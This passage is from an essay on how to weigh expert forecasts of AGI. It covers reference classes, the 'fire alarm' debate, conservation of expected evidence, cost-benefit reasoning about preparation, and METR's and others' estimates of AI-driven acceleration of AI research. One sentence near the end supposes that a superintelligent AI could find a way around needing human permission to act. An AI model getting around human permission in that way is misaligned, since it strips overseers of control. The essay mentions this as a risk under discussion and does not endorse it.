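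An expert who says "never" sometimes means a small probability rounded down to zero. Tetlock's forecasters had to answer in steps of 10% and were told to round anything closer to zero than to 10% down to zero, and 65% of their answers were zero. Ordinary speech is at least as imprecise. Fermi's "remote possibility", for example, turned out to mean 10%. Asking for a number is worthwhile because someone who truly gives a technology no chance could never learn from evidence that it was coming, since under Bayes' rule zero multiplied by any likelihood ratio is still zero.

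### Choosing the reference class

One common way to get a figure like the 20% in the example is to choose a reference class, a set of similar past cases, and see how often the event happened in it. The result depends heavily on which cases count as similar. In the nuclear questions that Tetlock and colleagues scored, five of 42 entries changed status within 25 years, or 12%. But they had asked only about plausible candidates. If they had included all of the world's 200 or so countries in both years, the same five changes would have given a rate of a little over 1%, because the total would have included countries like Iceland and Fiji that were never going to build a bomb.

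AGI could belong to several classes of technology. Some eminent scientists have called it impossible, as others did the aeroplane. Its supporters have promised it too early for decades, as have those of fusion power. It is also meant to match something nature already does. Brains show that human-level intelligence is physically possible, much as birds showed that flight was, while perpetual motion had no such example. And AGI is now the goal of one of the largest investments in history.

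This table shows how much the choice matters. It uses the same invented likelihood ratios as before:

| Probability from the reference class | After a worthless dismissal (ratio 1) | After a weak one (0.67) | After a strong one (0.11) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 2% | 1.3% | 0.2% |
| 20% | 20% | 14% | 3% |
| 50% | 50% | 40% | 10% |

A person who starts at 50% on AGI and drops to 10% after hearing a strong dismissal still gives it a far higher probability than someone who starts at 2% and hears no dismissal. Two people can therefore agree on how much to trust AI researchers and still disagree about AGI, because they began with different reference classes.

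No rule picks out the correct reference class. It is reasonable to try several, and to be suspicious of anyone who uses only one, particularly if they chose it after deciding what they thought. If the class is "technologies that experts dismissed", its base rate already reflects the dismissal, so lowering the probability of AGI again because an expert has dismissed it would count the same evidence twice.

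### Waiting for a fire alarm

Yudkowsky argued in 2017 that undecided listeners who wait for clearer evidence would not get it in time. He began with a 1968 experiment by the psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley, who had students answer questionnaires in a room that slowly filled with smoke. Students who were alone reacted 75% of the time, compared with 10% for students who sat with two actors pretending not to care. Five out of eight groups of three real students did nothing, even when the smoke made them cough.

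Yudkowsky thinks people hate to look panicky, so they try to appear calm and then take each other's calm as reassurance. In his view, a fire alarm helps mainly by making it socially acceptable to leave, because everyone knows that the others have heard it too.

The experiment also shows why a group's calm can be such poor evidence. Suppose an observer starts with a 20% probability that there is smoke, and people never react when there is none. Of the students who were alone with the smoke, 25% stayed calm, so seeing a lone student stay calm should lower the observer's probability to 6%. Of those who sat with two calm actors, 90% stayed calm despite the smoke, so seeing a student stay calm in that group should lower it only to 18%.

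Yudkowsky predicted that AGI would have no fire alarm, meaning that no event short of AGI itself would convince everyone that it was close and make it respectable to act. People can always argue about what an achievement means. When Deep Blue won at chess, for example, the main lesson was that a computer could play chess without much general intelligence. The lab heads had in effect said that they would believe AGI was near once they could see how to build it and their work no longer felt difficult, which would be too late.

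In a reply, Katja Grace of AI Impacts (2021) accepts that embarrassment makes people less cautious, but doubts that people need an alarm or that real fire alarms work as Yudkowsky says. In a filmed repeat of the smoke experiment, people sitting with calm actors stayed where they were even though an alarm was also ringing. Grace thinks concern normally builds up in steps. Someone remarks on a smell, someone else goes to look, and a few people risk embarrassment before the rest follow. She thinks this is how scientists came to worry about the ozone layer and about recombinant DNA (combining genes from different organisms). A 1976 report from the US National Academy of Sciences led several countries to restrict the gases that damage ozone, but a smaller group had already been worried.

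Yudkowsky thinks people must either act while they feel uncertain or wait until it is too late. Grace replies that someone whose best guess is that nothing needs doing shouldn't "jump into action" merely because no alarm will ring. She thinks they should keep watching the evidence and correct for the pressure to seem relaxed. Her examples have a selection effect of their own, since she chose dangers that people did come to worry about, which excludes any that everyone was too embarrassed to mention.

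Events since then partly support each of them. Yudkowsky was right that no single achievement would settle the matter. *What is an “AGI fire alarm”?* points out that people had proposed chess, Go and the Turing test as signs that AGI was imminent, and that machines succeeded at all three without producing agreement that it was. Another proposed sign was a gold medal at the Mathematical Olympiad. AI won one in 2025, but the following spring the median expert on the Forecasting Research Institute's panel still expected AGI in 2050. Yudkowsky also expected attitudes to stay much the same until very near the end, however, and concern instead became respectable roughly as Grace described. A few researchers spoke up first, then Hinton and Bengio, then the heads of the leading companies, and then more than a thousand of their employees. If AGI turns out to be only a year or two away, Yudkowsky could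 fairly say that attitudes did change only near the end.

Grace also points out that people *build* fire alarms. Students leave a dormitory when the bell rings largely because the university will penalize them if they don't. A government or company could similarly decide in advance which result would make it stop and investigate, while making the rule doesn't look like panic. An individual can write down now what would change their mind.

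### Expecting to be persuaded later

Writing this down can show that a person should change their mind already. The reason is a theorem that Yudkowsky calls *Conservation of Expected Evidence*. For any claim H and any evidence E that may or may not turn up:

P(H) = P(H | E) × P(E) + P(H | not E) × P(not E)

The average of the probabilities a person might hold later, weighted by how likely each one is, must equal the probability they hold now.

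The philosopher Joe Carlsmith applied this to AI in 2023, using GPT-6 as his example of a future model. Suppose you think there is an 80% chance that GPT-6 will be "scary smart", and you would put the probability of catastrophe at 50% if it is and 10% if it isn't. Your probability today should then be 42% (0.8 × 50% + 0.2 × 10%). If you said 10% because nothing frightening has happened yet, you would be ignoring the 80% chance you gave to GPT-6 being scary smart.

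Carlsmith thinks he made this mistake himself. He had published estimates of a 5% chance of an AI catastrophe by 2070 and a 65% chance that the dangerous kind of system would exist by then. Together these implied a risk of only about 8% if such systems did arrive. When he imagined facing machines better than people at science, strategy and persuasion, he expected to be much more worried than that, so he decided 5% was too low.

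The theorem also implies that the chance of your probability ever rising to *x* times its present level can't be more than 1/*x*. If you are at 1%, there can be at most a 10% chance that you will ever reach 10%, because a higher chance would already make the average of your possible future estimates greater than 1%. Carlsmith applies this to the philosopher David Thorstad, who had put the risk at about one in five million. Anyone who holds that figure must be at least 99.99% sure that they will never see evidence that raises it to 0.2%. Similarly, a sceptic might say "less than one in a thousand, until I see a paper in *Nature*". If there is a 10% chance of such a paper, and it would take them above 1%, they should already be above one in a thousand.

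The rule does allow people to predict which way their views will move. Carlsmith gives the example, which he credits to Grace, of a boat on a river. There is an 80% chance of a waterfall ahead, and a 10% chance that any waterfall is big enough to kill you, so your risk of death is 8%. If there is no waterfall, a sign further down will say so. You will probably see no sign, and your risk will then rise to 10%. A sceptic who thinks AGI is likely but probably safe is in the same position, and can reasonably expect to become a little more worried as AGI approaches, but not to go from 8% to 50%.

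The argument applies only to people who expect to become more worried because they will be better informed. Someone with a phobia of flying knows that they will feel sure of crashing once the plane takes off, but they shouldn't raise their estimate of the chance of a crash now.

The same rule applies to worried people. Someone who is 99.99% sure of catastrophe must think there is less than a 1% chance that their confidence will ever fall to 99%. Carlsmith once overheard a worried researcher say that he would accept empirical arguments for concern but only theoretical arguments for comfort. That breaks the rule, because if a bad result would raise your probability, the absence of one has to lower it at least slightly. *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* (Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2025) makes a similar complaint about Yudkowsky and Soares's book. The complaint is fair if a believer counts every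 alarming year as confirmation but ignores the quiet ones.

A shift in expert opinion is a reason to expect another in the same direction only if experts respond too slowly to evidence. Between 2022 and 2023, AI researchers brought their date for HLMI forward from 2060 to 2047. If they took proper account of the evidence in 2023, the 2047 date already includes what they learned from ChatGPT, and they could revise it either way next. AI forecasters may well respond too slowly, since they have repeatedly underestimated benchmark results, but a shift in their opinions would not show this by itself. Kokotajlo's team moved its dates later and then earlier again, so anyone who had extended the first change would have predicted the wrong direction.

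### Acting when the sceptics are probably right

People can decide what to do without settling on an exact probability. When Fermi gave his ten per cent, Rabi compared it to hearing from a doctor that he had a ten per cent chance of dying of pneumonia, and said he would "get excited about it". A patient with that risk should take the medicine even though he will probably recover.

Preparing for a disaster is worth the cost if

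*p* × *r* × *L* > *C*

where *p* is the probability of the disaster, *r* is the share of that probability that the preparation would remove, *L* is the loss and *C* is the cost. Suppose a listener who has heard the experts' dismissal gives superintelligence a 14% chance of arriving within twenty years, and a 10% chance of killing everyone if it does. The risk is then 1.4%, and a sceptic who says there will be no disaster is 98.6% likely to be right. But if a research programme could remove just one hundredth of that risk, it would save about 1.1 million lives on average (0.014 × 0.01 × 8 billion). These numbers are also only illustrative, but *p* could be a good deal smaller and the programme would still be worth paying for.

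With the figures above, this argument doesn't justify preparing for every unlikely disaster. At Thorstad's probability of one in five million, the same research programme would save about 16 lives on average, and governments could save far more by spending the money on vaccines. The objection that a large enough loss can justify preparing for almost anything is stronger against people who include all possible future generations in *L*, because that loss is so large that even Thorstad's probability would seem to require action. Very small probabilities are also mostly guesswork. Carlsmith imagines a person who, when pressed for the chance that the next US president will be a potato, answers one in 10⁵⁰ and then changes it to one in 10⁴⁰. The argument from stakes is most convincing when it counts only people alive today and uses a probability that doesn't depend on such guesses.

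Some preparation takes little effort. Yudkowsky suggested that anyone who planned to work on AI safety "later" should spend a couple of hours every six months devising the best plan they could and then publish it, however bad it was. Other measures use up scarce resources or could do harm. Money and talent that go into AI safety can't go into preventing pandemics. A rule that binds only careful developers may help careless ones overtake them, which would make *r* negative. And as Tetlock and colleagues note, experts who raise false alarms too often lose credibility, so a false alarm about AI could make people less willing to listen to a true one.

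Delay can also cause deaths. Suppose advanced AI would save a million people a year by speeding up medicine. A one-year pause would then have to reduce the risk of extinction by at least one in 8,000 to save more lives than it loses. Someone who puts the risk at 1.4% could reasonably support the pause if they thought it would remove about a hundredth of that risk. If Thorstad is right about the risk, even removing all of it would not save enough lives to justify the pause.

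## Scepticism about the speed and scale of change

A person can accept that machines will one day outdo people at almost everything and still think that forecasts of superintelligence by 2027 or 2030 are badly wrong. The mistakes of Newcomb and Rutherford hardly count against such a person, who isn't calling anything impossible. Williams, a philosopher, holds roughly this position and calls it "responsible AI scepticism". He divides the view that he doubts into three claims:

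1. Within a few years, AI will do most of the work of building better AI, which will speed up progress dramatically.
2. This will quickly produce systems far more capable than the best people at virtually every cognitive task.
3. Those systems will transform the world soon afterwards, perhaps fitting a century of technological progress into a decade.

Williams thinks the best sceptical arguments cast doubt on the speed and scale of the predicted changes, but not on their direction. If these arguments are right, self-improvement will be slower, superintelligence more uneven and less powerful, and social change more gradual. He admits that he knows of no conclusive argument for this position. Sceptics therefore have to accept that the other side may be right, and he thinks this should weigh heavily in collective decisions.

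His most general reason for doubt is that extraordinary things rarely happen, and the three claims together predict the largest and fastest change in human history. The claims also build on one another. If each had, for illustration, an even chance of being true given the ones before it, the chance that all three are true would be one in eight. But the fear of losing control of AI depends on only the first two, and the chance that both are true would be one in four. And the rarity of extraordinary events is only a reason for initial doubt, which evidence can overturn.

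### Slow adoption

*AI as Normal Technology* (2025), by the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, makes the best-known case against the third claim. They use "normal" to mean comparable to electricity or the internet, which took decades to change nearly everything. They distinguish three stages: inventing a method, turning it into useful products, and getting people and organizations to change how they work. A laboratory breakthrough directly speeds up only the first stage.

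The economic historian Paul David described how slowly American factories adopted electricity. Power stations began selling it in 1882, but in 1900 electric motors supplied less than 5% of the mechanical power in the country's factories, and their share reached half only around 1920. A steam-powered factory had one big engine turning long shafts, with the machines crowded around them. Owners who replaced the engine with one big motor gained little. The large gains came when owners gave each machine its own motor and rearranged the building to suit the work, which often meant waiting until the old factory wore out.

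Narayanan and Kapoor expect adoption to be slowest where mistakes are dangerous. Hospitals used a commercial program to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, after its maker had reported good accuracy. Independent researchers found it missed two thirds of cases.

One reply is that people took up chatbots very quickly. In one survey, about 40% of American adults had used generative AI by August 2024. Narayanan and Kapoor answer that trying a tool is different from relying on it, since the same survey implied that AI helped with only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours. Those figures are now old, and AI companies' revenue has since grown faster than most forecasters expected.

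A better reply is that superintelligence doesn't depend on adoption by the rest of the economy. A company that automates its own research can use the result itself, without waiting for customers to replace old equipment, and may never sell it. *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) reports interviews with 25 researchers, held in August and September 2025. Of the 20 who gave a clear view on whether companies would release models that can do AI research, half expected companies to keep such models to themselves, and only a fifth expected public release. If the first group is right, slow adoption could delay the effects on jobs and growth for decades without delaying superintelligence.

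### Limits on self-improvement

The first claim faces other obstacles. Researchers have to test their ideas, and tests take time and computer chips. Computing power came up as a possible limit in 11 of the 25 interviews, and data in five. Fifteen of the researchers also distinguished carrying out research from having good ideas, and often expected the ideas to be harder to automate. Two thought that ideas were easy to come up with and that the difficulty lay in recognizing the good ones. One doctoral student pointed out that human experts with decades of experience struggle with this too.

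Discoveries also tend to get harder. The economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues calculated in 2020 that doubling the density of computer chips took 18 times as many researchers as it had in the early 1970s. Engineers used better computers to design better chips throughout that period, but progress was steady rather than explosive.

AI self-improvement accelerates only if better AI speeds up research more than the growing difficulty of research slows it down. Suppose the first improvement takes twelve months. If each later improvement of the same size takes 80% as long as the one before, any number of them will fit into five years (12 ÷ 0.2 = 60 months), until progress reaches a physical limit. If each takes 120% as long, the tenth alone will take more than five years. People who agree that AI will build better AI can therefore still disagree widely about how fast it will improve.

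### What METR measured

METR's assessment of Anthropic is the best evidence so far on whether progress is accelerating. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR staff worked at the company for eleven weeks, interviewed about fifteen employees, and examined internal data on benchmarks, computing power, staffing and the use of AI. METR took no payment, though Anthropic let METR use its models for free.

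The main public measurement of the pace of AI progress uses Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmark results into one score. Since October 2025 the score has risen 1.9 times as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. This result depends heavily on unreleased models. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026) that someone who looked only at public models could see one sudden jump, with Anthropic's Mythos, and otherwise no change of pace.

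The figure is less certain than the interval suggests. Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that it ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when models from other companies are included. According to METR, the estimate may fall because the index understated how good Anthropic's earlier models were, which would make 1.9 too high, or because other companies tune their models more closely to benchmarks, which would make 1.4 too low.

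METR is confident that faster growth in the computing power used for training doesn't explain the acceleration. It tentatively attributes about 80% of the current speed-up to AI, though other causes probably mattered more in late 2025. It also found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

Outsiders can't check the last two conclusions. Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks and the reasons for thinking that AI is the main cause, saying it wanted to remove confidential information that could help competitors. Readers can examine the index but have to trust METR on the rest. METR has no obvious motive to flatter Anthropic. In a separate report, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR found it plausible that the company's July models had already crossed an early-warning threshold, though it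 agreed that the catastrophic risk from them was low.

### How much faster the researchers must be

Doubling the overall rate of progress takes much more than doubling the speed of the researchers. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, works this out in three steps. (She took no part in her METR colleagues' assessment and did not see the unredacted version.)

1. Progress comes from better software and from more computing power for training. If each normally supplies half, and computing power keeps growing at its old rate, software has to improve three times as fast to double the total (0.5 + 0.5 × 3 = 2). Cotra allows for a range of two to three times.
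2. Software progress in turn needs both researchers' work and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally, tripling the output without extra chips takes nine times as much work, because √9 = 3. The range becomes four to nine times.
3. Faster progress uses up the easy discoveries sooner, so the necessary speed-up grows. Cotra's rough guess is that it has now reached ten times.

A tenfold speed-up here means each researcher thinks, reads and types ten times faster, which is more valuable than having ten times as many staff. Cotra notes that the tenfold figure is surprisingly close to the twelvefold speed-up Anthropic's employees reported in informal polls.

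Tadepalli (2026), in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, thinks a sevenfold speed-up from AI is too large to believe. Tadepalli had at first used that figure and largely endorsed METR's findings. But a sevenfold speed-up would imply that Anthropic should be willing to fire 98% of its researchers, or lose 91% of its computing power for experiments, before giving up the latest AI. OpenAI has asked its own researchers a similar question. The median answer was that a team would give up 30% of its computing power or 40% of its staff to use the newest models instead of GPT-5.2. Tadepalli calculates that this implies researchers work only about 1.3 times as fast, which would speed up overall progress by 10–12%.

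Asking people what they would give up is better than asking how many times faster they work, since people easily remember one task that went ten times faster and forget the rest of the week. But the comparison was with GPT-5.2, which was already a capable programmer, so the answers don't measure any speed-up from that model. They also come from a company other than Anthropic, and Tadepalli accepts that the true speed-up at Anthropic was probably higher than 1.3.

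His other explanation is computing power for *experiments*, which METR did not rule out, although it did rule out computing power for training. When researchers become more productive, a sensible company gives them more chips to test their ideas. In one model that Tadepalli cites, twice the usual computing power for experiments would make overall progress 1.24 times as fast. Combining this with the 10–12% gain from faster researchers gives a speed-up of about 1.4. That is well short of METR's 1.9 but happens to match its estimate that includes other companies' models. If Tadepalli is right, the acceleration will last only as long as Anthropic can keep buying chips faster than before.

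He adds that Google DeepMind, which many people had dismissed, has nearly caught up in publicly released models. That would be surprising if the companies with the best internal AI were pulling steadily further ahead. However, DeepMind's unreleased models may still be behind.

### The forecast for 2027

Lifland and colleagues at the AI Futures Project, which produced *AI 2027*, drew a much more dramatic conclusion from METR's findings. If progress has sped up by a factor of 1.9 and AI caused 80% of the increase, progress is about 1.7 times as fast as it would be without AI. That estimate put AI-driven acceleration five months ahead of the *AI 2027* scenario.

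They forecast two milestones. A superhuman AI researcher is one so good that a company would rather keep it and fire all its human researchers than have the best human researchers in the world and no AI. A top-expert-dominating AI beats the best human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. They now think the first will probably arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows development, and they give the second a 35–65% chance of arriving before 2028. They reached a date for the superhuman researcher in several ways:

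| Method | Date |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent improvement in AI's research judgement | July to September 2027 |
| Extend the growth in the speed-up that Anthropic's staff report | Mid-2028 |
| Extend the share of research tasks that Anthropic has automated | Late 2027 |
| Extend the extra speed-up that comes with each point on the capabilities index | July or December 2027 |
| Use their full model, keeping only the runs that match a 1.7-fold speed-up now | February 2027 |

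Nearly all of these methods depend on data from one company, Anthropic, so their agreement is less impressive than it looks. If Anthropic's staff overrate their speed-up, or if extra chips explain much of the acceleration, several of the dates will move later. The full model also gives a later date when Lifland and colleagues require it to match their estimate for May 2026.

The forecast in *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) depends heavily on very recent news. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, February 2026) found that measurable progress was running at about 65% of the scenario's pace, and Lifland and Kokotajlo later raised this figure to about 75%. Even when Kokotajlo and his colleagues published the scenario, 2027 was only their single most likely year for AGI, and their median dates were later. Mowshowitz, who is deeply worried about AI,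 puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%. He thinks some people are overreacting by treating superintelligence in 2027 as the expected outcome rather than a serious possibility.

### From AI research to everything else

Tadepalli's most important objection is to the step between the two milestones. The AI Futures Project's model treats that step as another problem for AI researchers to solve, so in the model, evidence of faster AI research necessarily brings both milestones closer. People with long timelines usually dispute this step. METR examined only AI research, so its findings give them no reason to change their minds about other work.

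AI research is unusually easy to automate, because most of the work happens on a computer and gives quick feedback. An AI learning to run a hospital or negotiate a treaty would get feedback only after months or years, and would have far fewer examples to learn from. Epoch AI found a clear acceleration on several measures of AI ability, but warned that progress may not have sped up as much on tasks whose answers are harder to verify. The results of METR's November tests of judgement were consistent with that warning.

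The reply is that automated researchers could also work on making AI learn from less data. People learn to run hospitals from far less data than today's AI needs, so better methods must be possible, and a superhuman researcher might find them. Nobody knows whether that would take three months or fifteen years. An AI might also be dangerous before it could learn from as little data as people do.

### Doubts about the method

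In 2025, AAAI, which had convened the sceptical 2009 panel, published a report by another panel on the future of AI research. It included a survey of 475 people, most of them academics. About 76% thought it unlikely or very unlikely that "scaling up current AI approaches" would yield AGI.

The question was about one method of reaching AGI, so some people are wrong to cite the result as proof that experts don't expect AGI. A respondent could think that AGI needs one new idea and expect somebody to have it next year. "Current approaches" is also vague, because companies keep adding new techniques to the ones they scale up. Anyone who uses the 76% to argue that AGI is impossible makes the same mistake as Rutherford, who generalised from protons to every other method.

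The result matters for self-improvement. If current methods can't produce an AI that does research well, self-improvement won't start until people find better methods. If current methods can, the AI may find the better methods itself, and the limits of today's approach will matter much less. The survey question was about AGI, so the answers don't show how many respondents thought current methods could produce such an AI.

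Field and colleagues' interviews address that question more directly. The researchers at leading AI companies mostly saw a clear path to automating AI research, while several academics saw major obstacles. Each side had an explanation for the other's view. A professor said scepticism is part of academic culture, and a doctoral student said anyone who raised an intelligence explosion risked being "derided for being a bit of a crackpot". People at the companies said they had repeatedly seen arguments against AI progress turn out to be false. Sceptics answered that the companies have investors to impress, and some company researchers admitted that believers are more likely to take jobs there.

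These explanations largely offset one another, and the sample is too small to support firm conclusions. Only 25 of the 182 people invited took part, ten of them through personal contacts or referrals, and an AI model sorted the answers used to compare workplaces. The participants disagreed mainly about obstacles and dates. Only two of the 25 clearly rejected the idea that AI could recursively improve itself, and 20 called the automation of AI research one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI.

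### Which history fits

The technologies in the famous stories arrived suddenly, but most of them spread slowly. The Wrights flew in 1903, but ships carried more passengers across the Atlantic than aeroplanes did until the late 1950s. Fermi's reactor ran in 1942, but nuclear power has never supplied much more than a sixth of the world's electricity. Newcomb was wrong to say that people would not fly long distances, but a prediction in 1904 that aeroplanes would hardly affect ordinary travel for thirty years would have been right.

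The atomic bomb is the exception to slow adoption. Less than seven years passed between the discovery of fission and the destruction of Hiroshima, because one government paid for the whole project and it did not depend on millions of customers changing their habits. Automated AI research resembles the bomb in this way, since a few rich companies are doing it largely out of public view. The spread of AI through hospitals, schools and factories looks more like electrification. So the history of slow adoption supports doubts about Williams's third claim much better than doubts about his first.

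His second claim, that automated research would quickly lead to superintelligence, has no close precedent. Computers helped engineers design better computers, but people still did most of the thinking. A superintelligent AI might also speed up its own adoption, for instance by designing the new factory as well as the motor. It would still need somebody's permission to build the factory, unless it found a way around that, as people who worry about losing control of AI fear it might.

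### What would tell the two sides apart

Some observations over the next two years should favour one side or the other:

| Observation | If superintelligence is close | If change is slower |
|---|---|---|
| Progress inside AI companies, after allowing for extra chips | Keeps accelerating well beyond twice the old rate | Levels off, or returns towards the old rate |
| What researchers would give up to keep the newest AI | Most of their colleagues or chips | A minority of them |
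| Tasks that a computer can't mark | Improve soon after the checkable ones | Lag behind by years |
| Other office work, once AI outdoes the best AI researchers | Follows within months | Takes many years |

*Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration*, a 2025 pilot study by METR and the Forecasting Research Institute, offers a useful threshold for the first row. It defines rapid acceleration as progress more than three times as fast as before. METR's estimate for Anthropic is still well below that.

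Forecasts with dates provide another test. All of the AI Futures Project's methods predict a superhuman AI researcher by the middle of 2028. Mowshowitz says he would be surprised but not shocked if nothing close to one existed by the end of that year, assuming that nobody had slowed development. A deliberate slowdown would invalidate the test, because both sides would then expect a later date. Sceptics should name dates as well, because a prediction only that change will be "slower" than the boldest forecast is hard to prove wrong.

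The evidence that would settle the question soonest is the hardest for outsiders to see. Companies keep their progress on unreleased models and their use of chips secret, and even METR could publish only part of what it saw. Figures for economic growth and employment are public, but they would change late even if the boldest forecasts were right, so an ordinary-looking economy in 2027 would be only weak evidence for the sceptics.
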